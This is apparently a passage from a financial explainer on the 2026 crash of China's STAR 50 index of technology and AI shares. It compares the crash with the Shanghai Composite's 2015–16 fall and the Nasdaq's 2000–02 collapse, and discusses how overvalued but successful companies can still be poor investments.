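Past crashes suggest the STAR 50 could still fall much further. In the 53 foreign rallies that ended in a crash, the largest fall within two years averaged 65%, according to Greenwood and colleagues. A fall of that size from the June peak would take the STAR 50 to about 770, roughly 43% below its level on 4 December. Many of those crashes happened during the 2008 global financial crisis, so this isn't a forecast. But a 47% fall would not be unusually large for a burst bubble.

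### How does it compare with 2000 and 2015?

Two earlier crashes show how long it can take for prices to reach their lowest point. The figures below use closing levels.

| | STAR 50, 2026 | Shanghai Composite, 2015–16 | Nasdaq Composite, 2000–02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 2,208 (30 June) | 5,166 (12 June 2015) | 5,049 (10 March 2000) |
| Low | about 1,170 (26 November, so far) | 2,656 (28 January 2016) | 1,114 (9 October 2002) |
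| Fall | 47% | 49% | 78% |
| Time from peak to low | 5 months | 7½ months | 31 months |
| Rallies on the way down | about 11% in two days in July | 18% in July, 25% from August to December | 35% in 2000, 41% and 45% in 2001 |
| Largest one-day rise | 15.1% | 5.8% | 14.2% |

The Nasdaq's largest one-day rise came on 3 January 2001, after the US central bank unexpectedly cut interest rates. Like the STAR 50 on 27 November, the Nasdaq had lost about half its value and rose by around 15% after an official announcement. It then fell by another 57% before it reached its low. The STAR 50 may do better, but its jump doesn't prove that its fall is over.

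The Nasdaq's rallies were also large enough to persuade people that the fall had ended. Someone who bought in April 2001 was up 41% after seven weeks, but if they held on until October 2002, they lost about a third of their original investment.

The Shanghai Composite's crash in 2015 and 2016 was much broader than the 2026 fall in Chinese AI shares. The state rescue of July 2015 produced a short rally, but prices fell to new lows in August and again in January 2016. In June 2026, the index was still about a fifth below its peak of eleven years earlier.

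ChiNext is a better comparison for technology shares. It lost more than half its value in the summer of 2015, then rose by more than 50% that autumn. By October 2018 it was about 70% below its peak, and it didn't set another record until 2026. If the STAR 50 follows a similar path, it could recover strongly and then fall well below its current level.

The technologies behind these booms kept spreading after share prices fell. The number of internet users worldwide grew from about 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005. In China, enthusiasm for "Internet Plus", a government plan to bring the internet into other industries, helped drive up technology shares in 2015. Mobile payments and online services kept growing rapidly after the crash.

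Many of the companies that investors had favoured did much worse. D'Silva gives the example of fibre-optic networks. A technique introduced in 1996 let one cable carry 16 streams of data instead of one, and companies built far more capacity than customers needed. Several large network owners went bankrupt after the crash. In China, the video company Leshi, whose shares were among the most popular on ChiNext in 2015, ran out of money and left the stock exchange in 2020.

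A successful company can still be a poor investment if its shares cost too much. Cisco, which makes computer networking equipment, remained highly profitable as internet use grew, but its shares took more than 25 years to return to their March 2000 peak.
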